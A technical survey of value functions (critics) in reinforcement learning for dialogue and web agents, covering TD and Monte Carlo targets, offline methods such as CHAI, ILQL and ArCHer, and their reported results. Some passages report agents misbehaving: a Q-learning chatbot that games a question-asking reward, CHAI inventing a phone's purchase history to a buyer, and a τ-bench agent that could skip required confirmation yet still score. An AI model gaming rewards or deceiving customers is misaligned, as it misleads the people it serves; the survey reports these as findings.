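# Learned value functions over dialogue and environment state in language agents

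## Dialogues and web tasks as decision problems with values

A language agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over several steps, by talking with a person, operating a website or calling software tools. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent on a numerical reward, which in many tasks arrives only at the end of the episode. If an agent sends twelve messages and then fails, it receives a single reward of zero for all twelve, and that reward alone is not enough to identify which message caused the failure.

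One way to address this difficulty is with a value function, a learned model that estimates future reward from the current state of a conversation or browsing session. Developers can use the estimate in training, to reinforce messages that raised the expected reward, or at run time, to pick the most promising of several candidate messages. The value function is called the critic, and the language model that writes the messages is called the policy, or actor. Some training methods don't use a critic. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes PPO, which learns a value function and computes a separate score for each token (a word or word fragment), and GRPO, which drops the critic and computes one score for the whole episode.

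### Two tasks as decision processes

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

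In one customer-service task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, tell her to prefer whatever saves the most money and to ask how much she would save either way. The agent can send her messages or call the shop's database tools. Database calls have fixed results, but her replies can vary because a second language model plays the customer and samples them. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the database matches the only correct outcome (the bottle is returned and nothing else changes) and its messages contain both savings amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it receives 0. Yao, Shinn and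 colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing the return without asking for confirmation and still score 1. A critic trained on this reward would estimate the chance of scoring 1, whether or not the agent asked for confirmation.

The shopping task comes from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent types a query on the search page and clicks buttons on every other page. It moves from the search page to the results and then to a product, sometimes opening the product's details and going back, until it clicks "Buy" and the episode ends. All of these moves are deterministic. The reward is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that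 lowers the reward for the wrong type of product. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price. A waterproof black-and-blue sneaker at 80 dollars with a hard sole would earn 3/4. Every step before the purchase has a reward of zero, so a results page that lists the right shoe third is valuable only because the agent can go on to buy the shoe from there.

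### Why the history serves as the state

In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that an agent that cannot see the state and reacts only to its latest observation must do the same thing in every situation that looks the same. Mei Davis's message "yes, go ahead" is ambiguous in this way because it could authorise a return or an exchange, depending on what came before. The agent cannot see her preference for the larger saving until she mentions it.

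Their remedy is a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, which the agent updates after every action and observation. They illustrate it with a row of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of those three cells. It then tries to move east, which works 90% of the time, and does not see the goal. Its probabilities change from one third each to 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, it could learn nothing more about where it is from further details of the past.

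A dialogue agent can't compute an exact belief state, because nobody can list every customer and every preference. But an agent computes its belief from what it knew at the start and what it has since done and seen, so a model that receives the whole history has all the information that the belief would contain. The history also satisfies the Markov condition by construction, because the next history is the present one plus the agent's action and the reply. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of practice tasks for this kind of training, likewise uses the concatenation of all previous tokens as a Markov state, because the latest token alone does not suffice to predict the next. One hidden variable in its tasks is whether a car buyer is impatient, which the seller has to infer from the buyer's replies.

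Recent papers still follow this convention. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) treats the user's intent as something the agent cannot observe directly, and *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) conditions the policy on the interaction history for that reason. Both papers reserve the word "state" for the hidden situation, which includes the database and the customer's goal. A critic used during a real conversation cannot take that hidden state as input, and in research on critics "state" usually means the history. For example, *Digi-Q* (2025), a method for agents that control devices, uses the interaction log so far, joined to the current observation, as the state.

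When the state is the interaction history, it grows with every turn and almost never repeats, so a critic cannot simply average the outcomes of past visits to the same state. It has to generalise from similar histories.

### Return, value and advantage

The return is the total reward from some point on, with each later step counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now contributes 0.81 to the return. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. The expected return is then the total undiscounted reward the agent would collect on average.

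Three quantities follow, all relative to a stated policy π:

Q(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following π

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π would choose in s

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the action value, V the state value and A the advantage. When the only reward is a final 1 or 0 and γ is 1, V(s) is the probability of success from s. Other rewards give V a different meaning. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on a version of Twenty Questions that gives a reward of −1 at each step until the agent guesses the word, so an undiscounted value there is roughly the negative of the expected number of further questions.

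Suppose the service agent has just looked up both of Mei Davis's possible savings. Under its policy, half the time it reports the two sums and waits for her answer, after which it succeeds with probability 0.8. The other half of the time it processes the exchange immediately, which rules out success because the order can be changed only once. Neither action earns an immediate reward, so with γ = 1 the action values are 0.8 and 0, the state value is 0.4, and the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4.

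The advantage gives training a signal at the turn where the agent made the choice, including when it chose to ask a clarifying question. Such a question changes nothing in the database, but it can have a high action value because of what the answer allows the agent to do next.

The two kinds of value are tied together by the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the action and E is the average over what the customer or the website might do. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads.

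### Fitting the estimate: Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets

Monte Carlo regression waits until the episode ends and trains the value estimate for a state towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the Bellman equation and trains the estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

In an example conversation with three agent turns and γ = 0.9, the agent asks for the order number, reports the two savings, and then processes the return. It receives a reward of 1 at the last turn. The middle column below shows the critic's estimates before it trains on this conversation.

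| State before | Reward for the turn | Current estimate | Monte Carlo target | TD target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 |
| Turn 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Turn 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Monte Carlo regression raises all three estimates towards the outcome at once. TD learning raises the last one towards the same target but barely moves the first, because the target for turn 1 depends only on the old estimate for turn 2. Further passes over the data remove this difference. When the estimate for turn 3 reaches 1, the target for turn 2 becomes 0.90, and when the estimate for turn 2 reaches 0.90, the target for turn 1 becomes 0.81. The textbook chapter *RL temporal difference learning* gives the identity that relates the two methods' errors. With the estimates held fixed, the Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the TD errors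 from that point on. For turn 1, the sum is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.31, which equals the Monte Carlo target of 0.81 minus the old estimate of 0.50.

If an odd reply from the customer simulator at the end makes the same three turns earn 0, every Monte Carlo target drops to 0, even the one for the good second turn. The TD targets for turns 1 and 2 stay at 0.54 and 0.72. TD learning is therefore less affected by luck late in the episode, but it depends on estimates that may be wrong, and Che (2025) warns in *A Tutorial* that such errors compound over many steps.

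One might expect the two methods to agree after enough passes over a fixed set of recordings. They need not. *TD control* (2022), a set of lecture slides, points out that both settle down under repeated training on the same episodes, but on different answers. Imagine ten recorded conversations that all reach the point where the agent reports the two savings, eight of which succeed. In just one of the ten the agent had earlier demanded a photograph of the goods, and that one failed. Without discounting, Monte Carlo regression values the state after the demand at 0, the only outcome on record. TD learning values it at 0.8, because it led to a state from which eight in ten succeed. TD is nearer the truth if the failure was bad luck, and Monte Carlo is nearer if the demand annoyed the customer for good. (Strictly, when the state is the full history, those ten moments are ten different states,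 and the TD estimate gets to 0.8 only so far as the network treats the histories as alike.)

### Whose value?

The value of a state depends on how the agent will act later, so it is ambiguous until someone specifies the policy. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the training data is a fixed set of recordings. Levine and colleagues give the example of a shop's sales chatbot. Practice on live customers may cost too much, but the shop can record conversations that its human staff already have. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recordings, whether staff or an older model.

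Once the agent knows both savings, reporting the sums leads to success with probability 0.8 and an immediate exchange never does, assuming that everyone handles the rest of the conversation equally well.

| Policy | How often it reports the sums first | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 1 time in 4 | 0.2 |
| Current policy | 1 time in 2 | 0.4 |
| Best policy the data support | always | 0.8 |

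All three values are correct. The value of 0.2 reflects the habits of the recorded staff rather than a fact about the customer, so it does not mean that the conversation is nearly lost.

The training target determines which policy's value a critic approximates. Monte Carlo regression on recorded data estimates the behaviour policy's value, as does TD learning that uses the recorded next action. TD learning with next actions sampled from the policy being trained estimates that policy's value, as in actor-critic methods. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action and so aims to estimate the value of the best possible policy.

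Taking the maximum is risky when the data are fixed. Suppose no recorded agent ever offered Mei Davis a free replacement bottle. The network will still output a value for that offer, and if the value is too high, taking the maximum selects the error and passes it back to earlier turns. Zhou and colleagues report that optimising the action values directly in this setting often leads to severe overestimation. Offline methods therefore look for the best policy among actions that the recordings contain. One way to approximate that maximum is expectile regression, a squared-error fit that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. As Che notes, the data still limit how well the policy can perform, but it can do better than every recorded conversation. Doing so requires joining a good opening from one failed episode to a good ending from another, a skill that Abdulhai and colleagues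 call trajectory stitching.

### Tokens or utterances as actions

So far an action has been a whole message or command. But a language model writes one token at a time, so each token can also be treated as an action. Ten turns of 64 tokens each (Zhou and colleagues give 64 as a typical upper length) then involve 640 decisions instead of ten.

The longer chain of token-level decisions makes it harder to connect a late reward to an early choice, because one-step TD learning has to carry the information back through up to 640 estimates. The discount also needs rescaling. With a factor of 0.95 per turn, a reward at the tenth turn is worth about 0.63 at the first. Applied per token, the same factor would shrink it to less than 10⁻¹⁴ at the first token, so the equivalent per-token factor is about 0.9992. Zhou and colleagues report that ILQL, a token-level method, needed more than ten days to converge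 on one of their tasks, whereas imitating the best recorded episodes took less than a day. These times date from 2024 and mostly involved very small models, so they mean little now, but the token-level chain is still up to 64 times as long.

Treating a whole utterance as one action, rather than each token, means fewer decisions per conversation but far more options for each decision. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a critic can output a value for every possible next token at once. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible 64-token utterances, so no method can compare them all. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls learning optimal action values over such a combinatorial space intractable. Its system builds each response from several shorter utterances, chosen one by one, which reduces the options per decision but increases the number of decisions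 per conversation.

*A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (2022) treats the agent's whole next utterance as the action, the user's response as the transition and the user's satisfaction as the reward. *Digi-Q* also scores whole commands. Even with a good utterance-level critic, a policy still has to produce tokens, so ArCHer uses a hierarchical formulation that nests a token-level process inside each turn. *ATPO* (2026) applies this scheme to medical dialogue.

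Whatever the unit of action, a critic assigns a number to a state, usually before any reward has arrived. Does that number measure the state's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness for getting later reward, or does it only track features that were correlated with success in the recorded data? If the number is accurate, can a person learn from it what the agent is pursuing, or only how well the agent is doing?

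## Learning values from recorded dialogues

Plain Q-learning does badly on recorded conversations because its training target uses the highest estimated value among possible next replies, which tends to be an overestimate for a reply that doesn't appear in the data.

Training targets can be too high even if the critic's estimates are right on average. Suppose that five unrecorded replies would each lead to success half the time, and that the critic estimates their values at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The highest estimate, 0.7, becomes the training target for the previous turn. If the estimates at that turn scatter around 0.7 in the same way, their maximum is 0.9, and one turn earlier it is 1.1, which is more than the largest reward the agent can earn. An agent that practised on live customers would send the overrated reply, fail about half the time and lower its estimate, but an agent trained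 on a fixed set of recordings gets no such correction.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, encountered this problem with open-ended chat. They put a varied set of chatbots online, collected 45,179 pairs of user message and bot response, and trained new bots on them with rewards that included user laughter, positive sentiment and asking questions. The plain Q-learning bot exploited the reward for questions by asking only questions, always at the maximum length, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" that appear nowhere in the data.

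Eighty people then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a possible total of 35. Plain Q-learning scored 8.70. Running the critic several times with random parts of the network switched off, and keeping the lowest estimate, raised the score to 9.38. Penalising the policy for departing from a pretrained language model raised it more, to 12.18. Other bots, each trained with such a penalty on a single reward, scored between 12.05 and 15.48, and the best of these learned to avoid repetition. The language model with no reinforcement learning scored 16.03.

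The bots with the language-model penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from people than the untouched model did, so they improved on part of what their reward measured. People still rated their conversations lower. Jaques and colleagues cite repetition as a reason, and suspect that the small dataset kept the bots within a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

### Choosing among sampled replies

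Taking the maximum over only a handful of replies written by a language model is one way to keep nonsense out of it. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in a chatbot that haggles over prices. Its data are conversations about 6,682 advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist, with one paid worker playing the buyer and another the seller. The chatbot plays the seller and receives a reward of ten times the sale price as a fraction of the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. A guaranteed sale at 70% of the list price therefore earns 7, and holding out for the full price is better only if the buyer accepts more than 90% of the time.

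Before training the critic, the researchers fine-tune GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) on the recorded negotiations and have it write five possible replies for every turn. The training target for a recorded reply is then

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over sampled replies a′ only.

The replies contain a placeholder for the price, and the system fills it with a random figure between 70% and 100% of the last offer.

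In a live negotiation, CHAI's language model writes five replies to the buyer's latest message, the system draws five prices, and the critic scores all 25 combinations. The system then samples one with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the critic's score. Verma and colleagues found that always choosing the highest-scoring combination made the agent's behaviour less diverse.

A sampled reply is usually fluent, but the critic can overrate it because it is not in the recordings. One variant of CHAI therefore adds a penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of sampled replies and raises the value of the recorded one. Another variant keeps the sampled text but trains a network to propose prices, with a penalty for straying from the pattern of the recorded offers.

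Each agent negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. The CQL variant of CHAI closed a deal in 88.7% of negotiations and earned an average of 67% of the list price, counting failed negotiations as zero. CHAI with no penalty reached 81.9% and 65%, and the variant with the price network reached 79.8% and 65%. GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning but no critic reached 32.9% and 21%, so most of the gain came from using a critic to score sampled replies, whichever variant was used. An older agent that chose among hand-designed dialogue moves earned about as much as CHAI (66%), though it closed fewer deals than the CQL variant (80.4%).

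Sixteen people also negotiated with three of the agents and rated them on fluency, coherence, relevance and human likeness. CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20, against 12.84 for the language model alone and 11.25 for a version of the older agent. The ratings don't measure whether the critic helps CHAI get good prices from people.

A high value in this task also doesn't indicate that a reply is honest. In one sample conversation, CHAI tells the buyer of a phone that it bought the phone new from an Apple store and used it for only a month, though the advertisement contains neither claim. Verma and colleagues concede that the objective gives CHAI no incentive to be truthful.

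### Values without a maximum

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, introduced, dispenses with sampled replies during training. It treats each token as an action and learns only from tokens that recorded agents actually wrote. Its two value losses come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a general method for offline training:

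Q loss = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

V loss = |τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The Q loss is the temporal-difference error, with V(s′) replacing the maximum in plain Q-learning. The V loss therefore has to make V approximate a maximum over the recorded actions. The term 1[…] equals 1 if Q(s, a) is below V(s) and 0 otherwise, so the loss weights the squared error by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when V is too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines the τ-expectile of the action values as the number that minimises this asymmetric loss.

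Suppose that the data contain three equally common actions in some state, with action values 0, 0 and 1. At the minimum, the weighted pull upwards equals the weighted pull downwards:

τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ) · 2V

At τ = 0.5 both sides have the same weight, and V is the average, 0.33. At τ = 0.9 the equation becomes 0.9(1 − V) = 0.2V, so V is 0.82. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 1, the best value in the data. The calculation uses only recorded actions.

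The choice of τ also changes which policy V describes. In the return-or-exchange example, the state was worth 0.2 under the recorded staff, who reported the savings first in one conversation out of four, and 0.8 under the best policy. With τ = 0.9, the expectile is 0.6, the state's value under an imaginary employee who reports the savings first three times out of four. Someone who doesn't know τ can't tell whether a V of 0.6 describes a fairly good state under ordinary staff or a worse state under better staff.

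Setting τ close to 1 makes V depend on a few of the highest estimates, some of which are high by mistake. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high expectile lowered IQL's total return by 16.2% on tasks outside language. Snell and colleagues tried τ values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on most of their tasks.

As another safeguard against overestimation, ILQL's network has two Q heads, small output layers that start from different random weights. The V loss uses the smaller of their two estimates, so V is trained toward an overestimate only if both heads overestimate. The estimates come from a slowly updated copy of the network, which stops the training targets from shifting with every step.

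### From values to words

A critic alone doesn't write anything. ILQL combines it with a behaviour model, which is a language model that imitates the recorded agents, and multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here π_β is the behaviour model, and the number β sets how strongly the values affect the policy. Suppose two possible next tokens have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and advantages of −0.1 and +0.3, with β = 4. The products are 0.6 × e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40 and 0.4 × e^(1.2) ≈ 1.33. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.77, so the token that was less likely is now the more likely one. V(s) is the same for both tokens and cancels in the division, so the action values affect the policy only through their differences.

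With β = 0 the agent imitates the recordings, and with a very large β it always takes the token with the highest Q. A higher β usually earns more reward but makes the text less varied. In a small study by Snell and colleagues, people compared sets of comments generated with the same critic at β = 4 and β = 32, and judged the β = 4 set more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons.

The exponential also makes the rule fragile. Imagine a third token with a base probability of only 0.001 and a mistaken advantage of +2. At β = 4 its multiplier is almost 3,000, and it ends up with a probability of about 63%. To prevent this, ILQL adds a conservative term to the training loss, equal to α times

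−log [exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))]

where a is the recorded token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with action values in place of the usual scores. It raises the recorded token's value relative to all the others. It does the same job as CHAI's penalty, but it costs very little, because a token-level critic already outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers set α by hand, from 0.0001 to 1.0 depending on the task, and found that performance did not depend much on it.

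An older extraction rule puts the preference for good actions into the policy's weights instead. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, but each action counts in proportion to its exponentiated advantage. In the original version, from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), the advantage is the recorded return minus V, and β divides it. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) notes that the critic there estimates the returns of whatever policy gathered the data. IQL uses the same rule with Q − V as the advantage, and multiplies by β:

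AWR loss = −exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

In the example with two tokens, each recorded instance of the better token would count about five times as much as an instance of the worse one. If the worse token makes up 60% of the recorded instances and the better one 40%, a policy that fits this loss perfectly gives them probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77, as ILQL does. The two rules have the same target policy, but AWR needs a new training run for each β, and a few actions with very large weights can dominate its updates.

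Snell and colleagues compared the extraction rules on one of their dialogue tasks, using the same critic. Decoding with the critic scored −5.57, and AWR scored −5.96. Across settings, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.82 for AWR and 0.46 for decoding with the critic. AWR's practical advantage is that the finished policy runs without a critic. The Digi-Q paper compares AWR with other extraction rules for device control.

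### What ILQL gained from its values

A good opening sometimes looks bad in recorded data because most of the people who used it went on to play badly. Snell and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this flaw from Wordle, a game in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every wrong guess. In 9% of the games, a strong player chose informative words throughout. In 45.5%, a saboteur opened with the same two words as the strong player and then kept repeating them. A mediocre player played the remaining games.

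The strong opening led to failure about five times out of six in these data, so its average return was poor. The researchers compared ILQL with single-step RL, the same system with τ = 0.5, which estimates the recorded players' average return. ILQL more often gave the better move the higher action value. This is direct evidence that the expectile can make a critic value a state by what a competent player could achieve from it, although the researchers designed the dataset to produce this difference.

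On records of human play the difference was much smaller. The researchers took 214,930 games from Twitter, where players post the coloured feedback but not their words, and filled in words that fitted the colours. They reported these average scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ILQL | −2.13 |
| Single-step RL | −2.23 |
| Imitating the best games | −2.38 |
| Imitating all games | −2.61 |
| Strong hand-written player | −1.75 |

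Each score has an error of about 0.03 or less, so ILQL's lead over single-step RL is probably real, but it amounts to one guess in every ten games.

The dialogue experiment used Visual Dialogue, a dataset in which one speaker asks questions about a picture that the other can see. The agent asks the questions, and an older model simulates the partner. The agent gets −1 per turn until a separate model can pick out the picture well enough from the conversation. Snell and colleagues also tried two altered rewards. The yes/no reward subtracts 2 whenever the partner's whole answer is "yes" or "no". The stricter reward also penalises other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell".

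| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no reward | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitating the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitating all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard reward, ILQL was no better than imitation. The ILQL paper attributes this to the human questions already being close to optimal for that reward. ILQL gained a great deal only when the reward was one the recorded speakers had not been pursuing. The penalties in this new reward depend on the partner's words rather than the agent's, so a useful critic has to anticipate the answer while the agent is still writing the question. Most of the benefit came from having any value function. On the yes/no reward, single-step RL accounts for about 94% of ILQL's improvement over plain imitation.

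The researchers also used this task to compare tokens with utterances as the unit of action. A version of ILQL that evaluates whole utterances scored −5.89 and took about 22 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 seconds for the token-level version. Their adaptation of CHAI matched token-level ILQL at −5.57, but took 12 seconds per dialogue and was more sensitive to its settings. It also needed more than 30 hours on one graphics processor to sample replies before training. Token-level values therefore needed less computation on this task, but were not more effective than a well-tuned utterance-level critic. All of these systems used small GPT-2 models, and the timings do not apply to current hardware.

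### Lucky replies

Customers are unpredictable, and a poor message sometimes gets a good response. ILQL is meant to average out this luck. Q is trained with a squared-error loss, so if an agent sends the same message in the same situation to ten customers, Q approaches the average outcome. V is weighted towards the best of the agent's actions, but it is fitted to these averages rather than to individual outcomes. At the token level, the randomness comes from the customer's response after the agent ends its turn, because each earlier token is just appended to the history.

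This protection depends on repetition, and a full conversation history almost never occurs twice. Suppose that ten agents make the same offer in ten slightly different conversations, and that three customers happen to accept while seven refuse. The offer is worth 0.3. If the network treats the ten histories as alike, it learns a Q of 0.3 for all of them, and V is 0.3 as well. But a network that memorises each conversation learns a Q of 1 for three of the offers and 0 for the other seven. If V still treats the histories as alike, it has to fit what look like three good actions and seven bad ones:

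0.9 × 3(1 − V) = 0.1 × 7V

This gives a V of 0.79 for a situation worth 0.3. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous turn, so whatever the agent said in that turn gets some of the credit for the customers' good mood.

Neither of ILQL's safeguards prevents this. Both Q heads train on the same lucky outcome, and the conservative term favours recorded tokens whether or not they were good choices. A lower τ helps, since V at τ = 0.5 would be 0.3 again, but mediocre choices in the data then pull V down more. In ILQL the Q and V heads share a network, so the split between memorising and generalising will rarely be as clean as in this example. The severity of the problem depends on the amount of data and how closely the network fits it.

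Snell and colleagues tested noisy rewards using four million Reddit comments. A filter scored each comment 0, −5 or −10 for toxicity, and an agent trained with ILQL learned to write replies that score well. It averaged 0.0, the best possible score, while a model that imitated only non-toxic comments averaged −0.74. The researchers then randomly replaced every −5 in the training data with 0 or −10. The ILQL agent stayed at 0.0, but the imitation model fell to −1.61 because some toxic comments had been rescored as 0 and entered its training data.

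This shows that a critic can average out noise when it has millions of examples. It isn't evidence for a high expectile, because single-step RL also scored 0.0 in both conditions, and ILQL used an expectile of only 0.6 here. The task also ends after one reply. In a long negotiation, several unpredictable answers come between an early message and the reward, and there are far fewer conversations to learn from.

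### Single responses and rewritten conversations

A critic that can combine the opening of one episode with the ending of another is useful only if the task allows such combinations. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu et al., 2023) studies a task that mostly does not. Its models write one response in a customer-service or booking conversation and receive a reward of 1 if its meaning is close enough to what the human said at that point, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Nothing the customer says later affects the reward. The training data are responses generated by a language model and labelled using the same score.

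The researchers compared ILQL with two simpler methods. One fine-tunes the model on its high-scoring responses. The other, the Decision Transformer, learns to generate responses of a stated quality and is then asked for the highest quality. ILQL was better at ranking responses than at generating them, so the researchers used it to choose among responses from the original model. On a retail dataset, 28.5% of its choices earned the reward, compared with 25.1% for choices based on the model's own probabilities and 26.6% for the better of the two simpler methods. On a film-ticket dataset, ILQL and the Decision Transformer were about level, at 43.9% and 44.2%.

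Sodhi and colleagues had expected the two to be comparable. Every partial response in this task has only one history, so there are no overlapping episodes to combine. Their results support using a critic to rank candidates but can't show whether critics learn the value of a turn whose benefit comes later.

For tasks with many turns, the recorded dialogues can limit what an agent learns. An expectile close to 1 finds the best recorded action, which is little use if nobody in the data persuaded a sceptic or calmed an angry customer. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding synthetic dialogues to the data. A language model identifies weak messages in a finished dialogue and suggests better ones, which is easier once the other person's reactions are known. A second model, fine-tuned on the original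 dialogues, continues the conversation from each new message, and a third estimates the reward. Hong, Lin and colleagues then train an agent with ILQL on the original and new dialogues together.

One of their datasets contains 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give up to two dollars to the charity Save the Children. The rewriting enlarged it to five times its size. With 400 conversations per agent against simulated donors, the agents raised these average amounts:

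| Agent | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ILQL on original and rewritten dialogues | $0.85 |
| ILQL on dialogues that GPT-3.5 invented from scratch | $0.64 |
| Imitating the best original and rewritten dialogues | $0.51 |
| Imitating the best original dialogues | $0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 with a list of persuasion strategies | $0.40 |

The agents in the first and third rows had access to the same rewritten dialogues, so the 34-cent gap between them is good evidence that the learned values added something beyond better examples. Hong and colleagues saw the difference mainly with sceptical donors. Imitation agents, which had trained only on successful conversations, kept repeating emotional appeals after a refusal, while the ILQL agent tried to answer the donor's objection.

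With 15 real people, the ILQL agent with rewritten data raised $0.57 on average, and the agent that imitated the best of the same dialogues raised $0.35. But the lead over the other agents nearly disappeared, since ILQL with invented data raised $0.52 and GPT-3.5 with its list of strategies raised $0.51. The standard deviations, from $0.40 to $0.75, were larger than any of these differences. The researchers point out that half of their simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the real ones. The agent may also have done better in simulation because language models both wrote the donors' lines in the rewritten dialogues and played the donors in the simulated test. A critic trained on such dialogues estimates how simulated donors would respond, and its values are accurate for real donors only to the extent that the simulated ones behave like them. The researchers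 knew that language models without fine-tuning made donors too agreeable, so they trained an additional model on the least successful quarter of the dialogues to produce harder cases.

### Later versions and current use

ILQL's Q and V heads start from random weights and learn everything they know about value from the recorded dialogues. *Q-SFT* (2024) avoids new heads by using a language model's own token probabilities as the value estimates. It fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model to imitate the data, and another copy with a weighted form of the same next-token loss. The agent then chooses tokens by

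π(a | s) ∝ π_φ(a | s) · exp(β · p_θ(a | s))

where π_φ is the imitating copy and p_θ is the probability from the weighted copy. Because a probability can't exceed 1, no token's multiplier can exceed e^β. At β = 4 that is about 55, so a token with a base probability of 0.001 can never rise above about 5%, however badly the critic overrates it. (The two methods measure value on different scales, so the same β doesn't have the same strength in both.)

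Abdulhai and colleagues released LMRL-Gym with an open-source toolkit of offline methods, some of which use value functions, because they thought the field lacked stable algorithms for multi-turn conversations. ArCHer, which scores whole utterances, also has an offline variant.

Outside dialogue, the underlying losses remain in regular use. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents IQL as a way to improve on recorded behaviour without maximising over actions that the data do not support. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds on the same expectile loss, typically with a τ of 0.7, and on the smaller of two Q estimates. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) applies the losses to agents that receive a goal as input. The evidence from dialogue is older, and the experiments with CHAI, ILQL and hindsight regenerations all trained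 models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Current models write much better replies without a critic, so it is unclear how much a critic trained on recordings would still improve them.

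## Critics that score whole utterances and train token-by-token policies

CHAI's critic picks the best of a few sampled replies, but the language model that writes them never improves. If all the replies are poor, the agent sends a poor reply. ArCHer also has a critic that scores whole utterances, but it uses the scores to train the language model. Zhou and colleagues treat the critic's score for a finished utterance as the reward for its tokens.

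### One update of ArCHer

ArCHer normally learns online, from the agent's own episodes. In each round of training, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes (128 in most of the experiments) and stores every turn in a replay buffer as the history s, the utterance a, the reward r and the next history s′. The buffer keeps turns from earlier rounds, so training can reuse them many times.

The critic then trains on turns from the buffer, with 50 updates per round. It has a Q part and a V part, with these losses:

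Q loss = (Q(s, a) − r − γV̄(s′))²

V loss = (V(s) − Q̄(s, a′))²

The bars mark slowly updated copies, which keep the targets stable, as in ILQL. In the Q loss, a is the utterance in the buffer. In the V loss, a′ is a new utterance that the current policy writes for the same history. The critic scores this new utterance, but it is never sent to anyone. V therefore approaches the average score of the utterances the current policy would write for that history.

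ArCHer can learn from old turns because it samples a′ from the current policy. An utterance in the buffer may come from an older policy, but Q takes the utterance as an input, and V estimates what would happen afterwards under the current policy. Monte Carlo regression would instead train on the recorded returns, which depend on how older policies finished their episodes. When Zhou and colleagues tried it with a buffer limited to the three latest policies, the agent learned faster at first but did not improve reliably.

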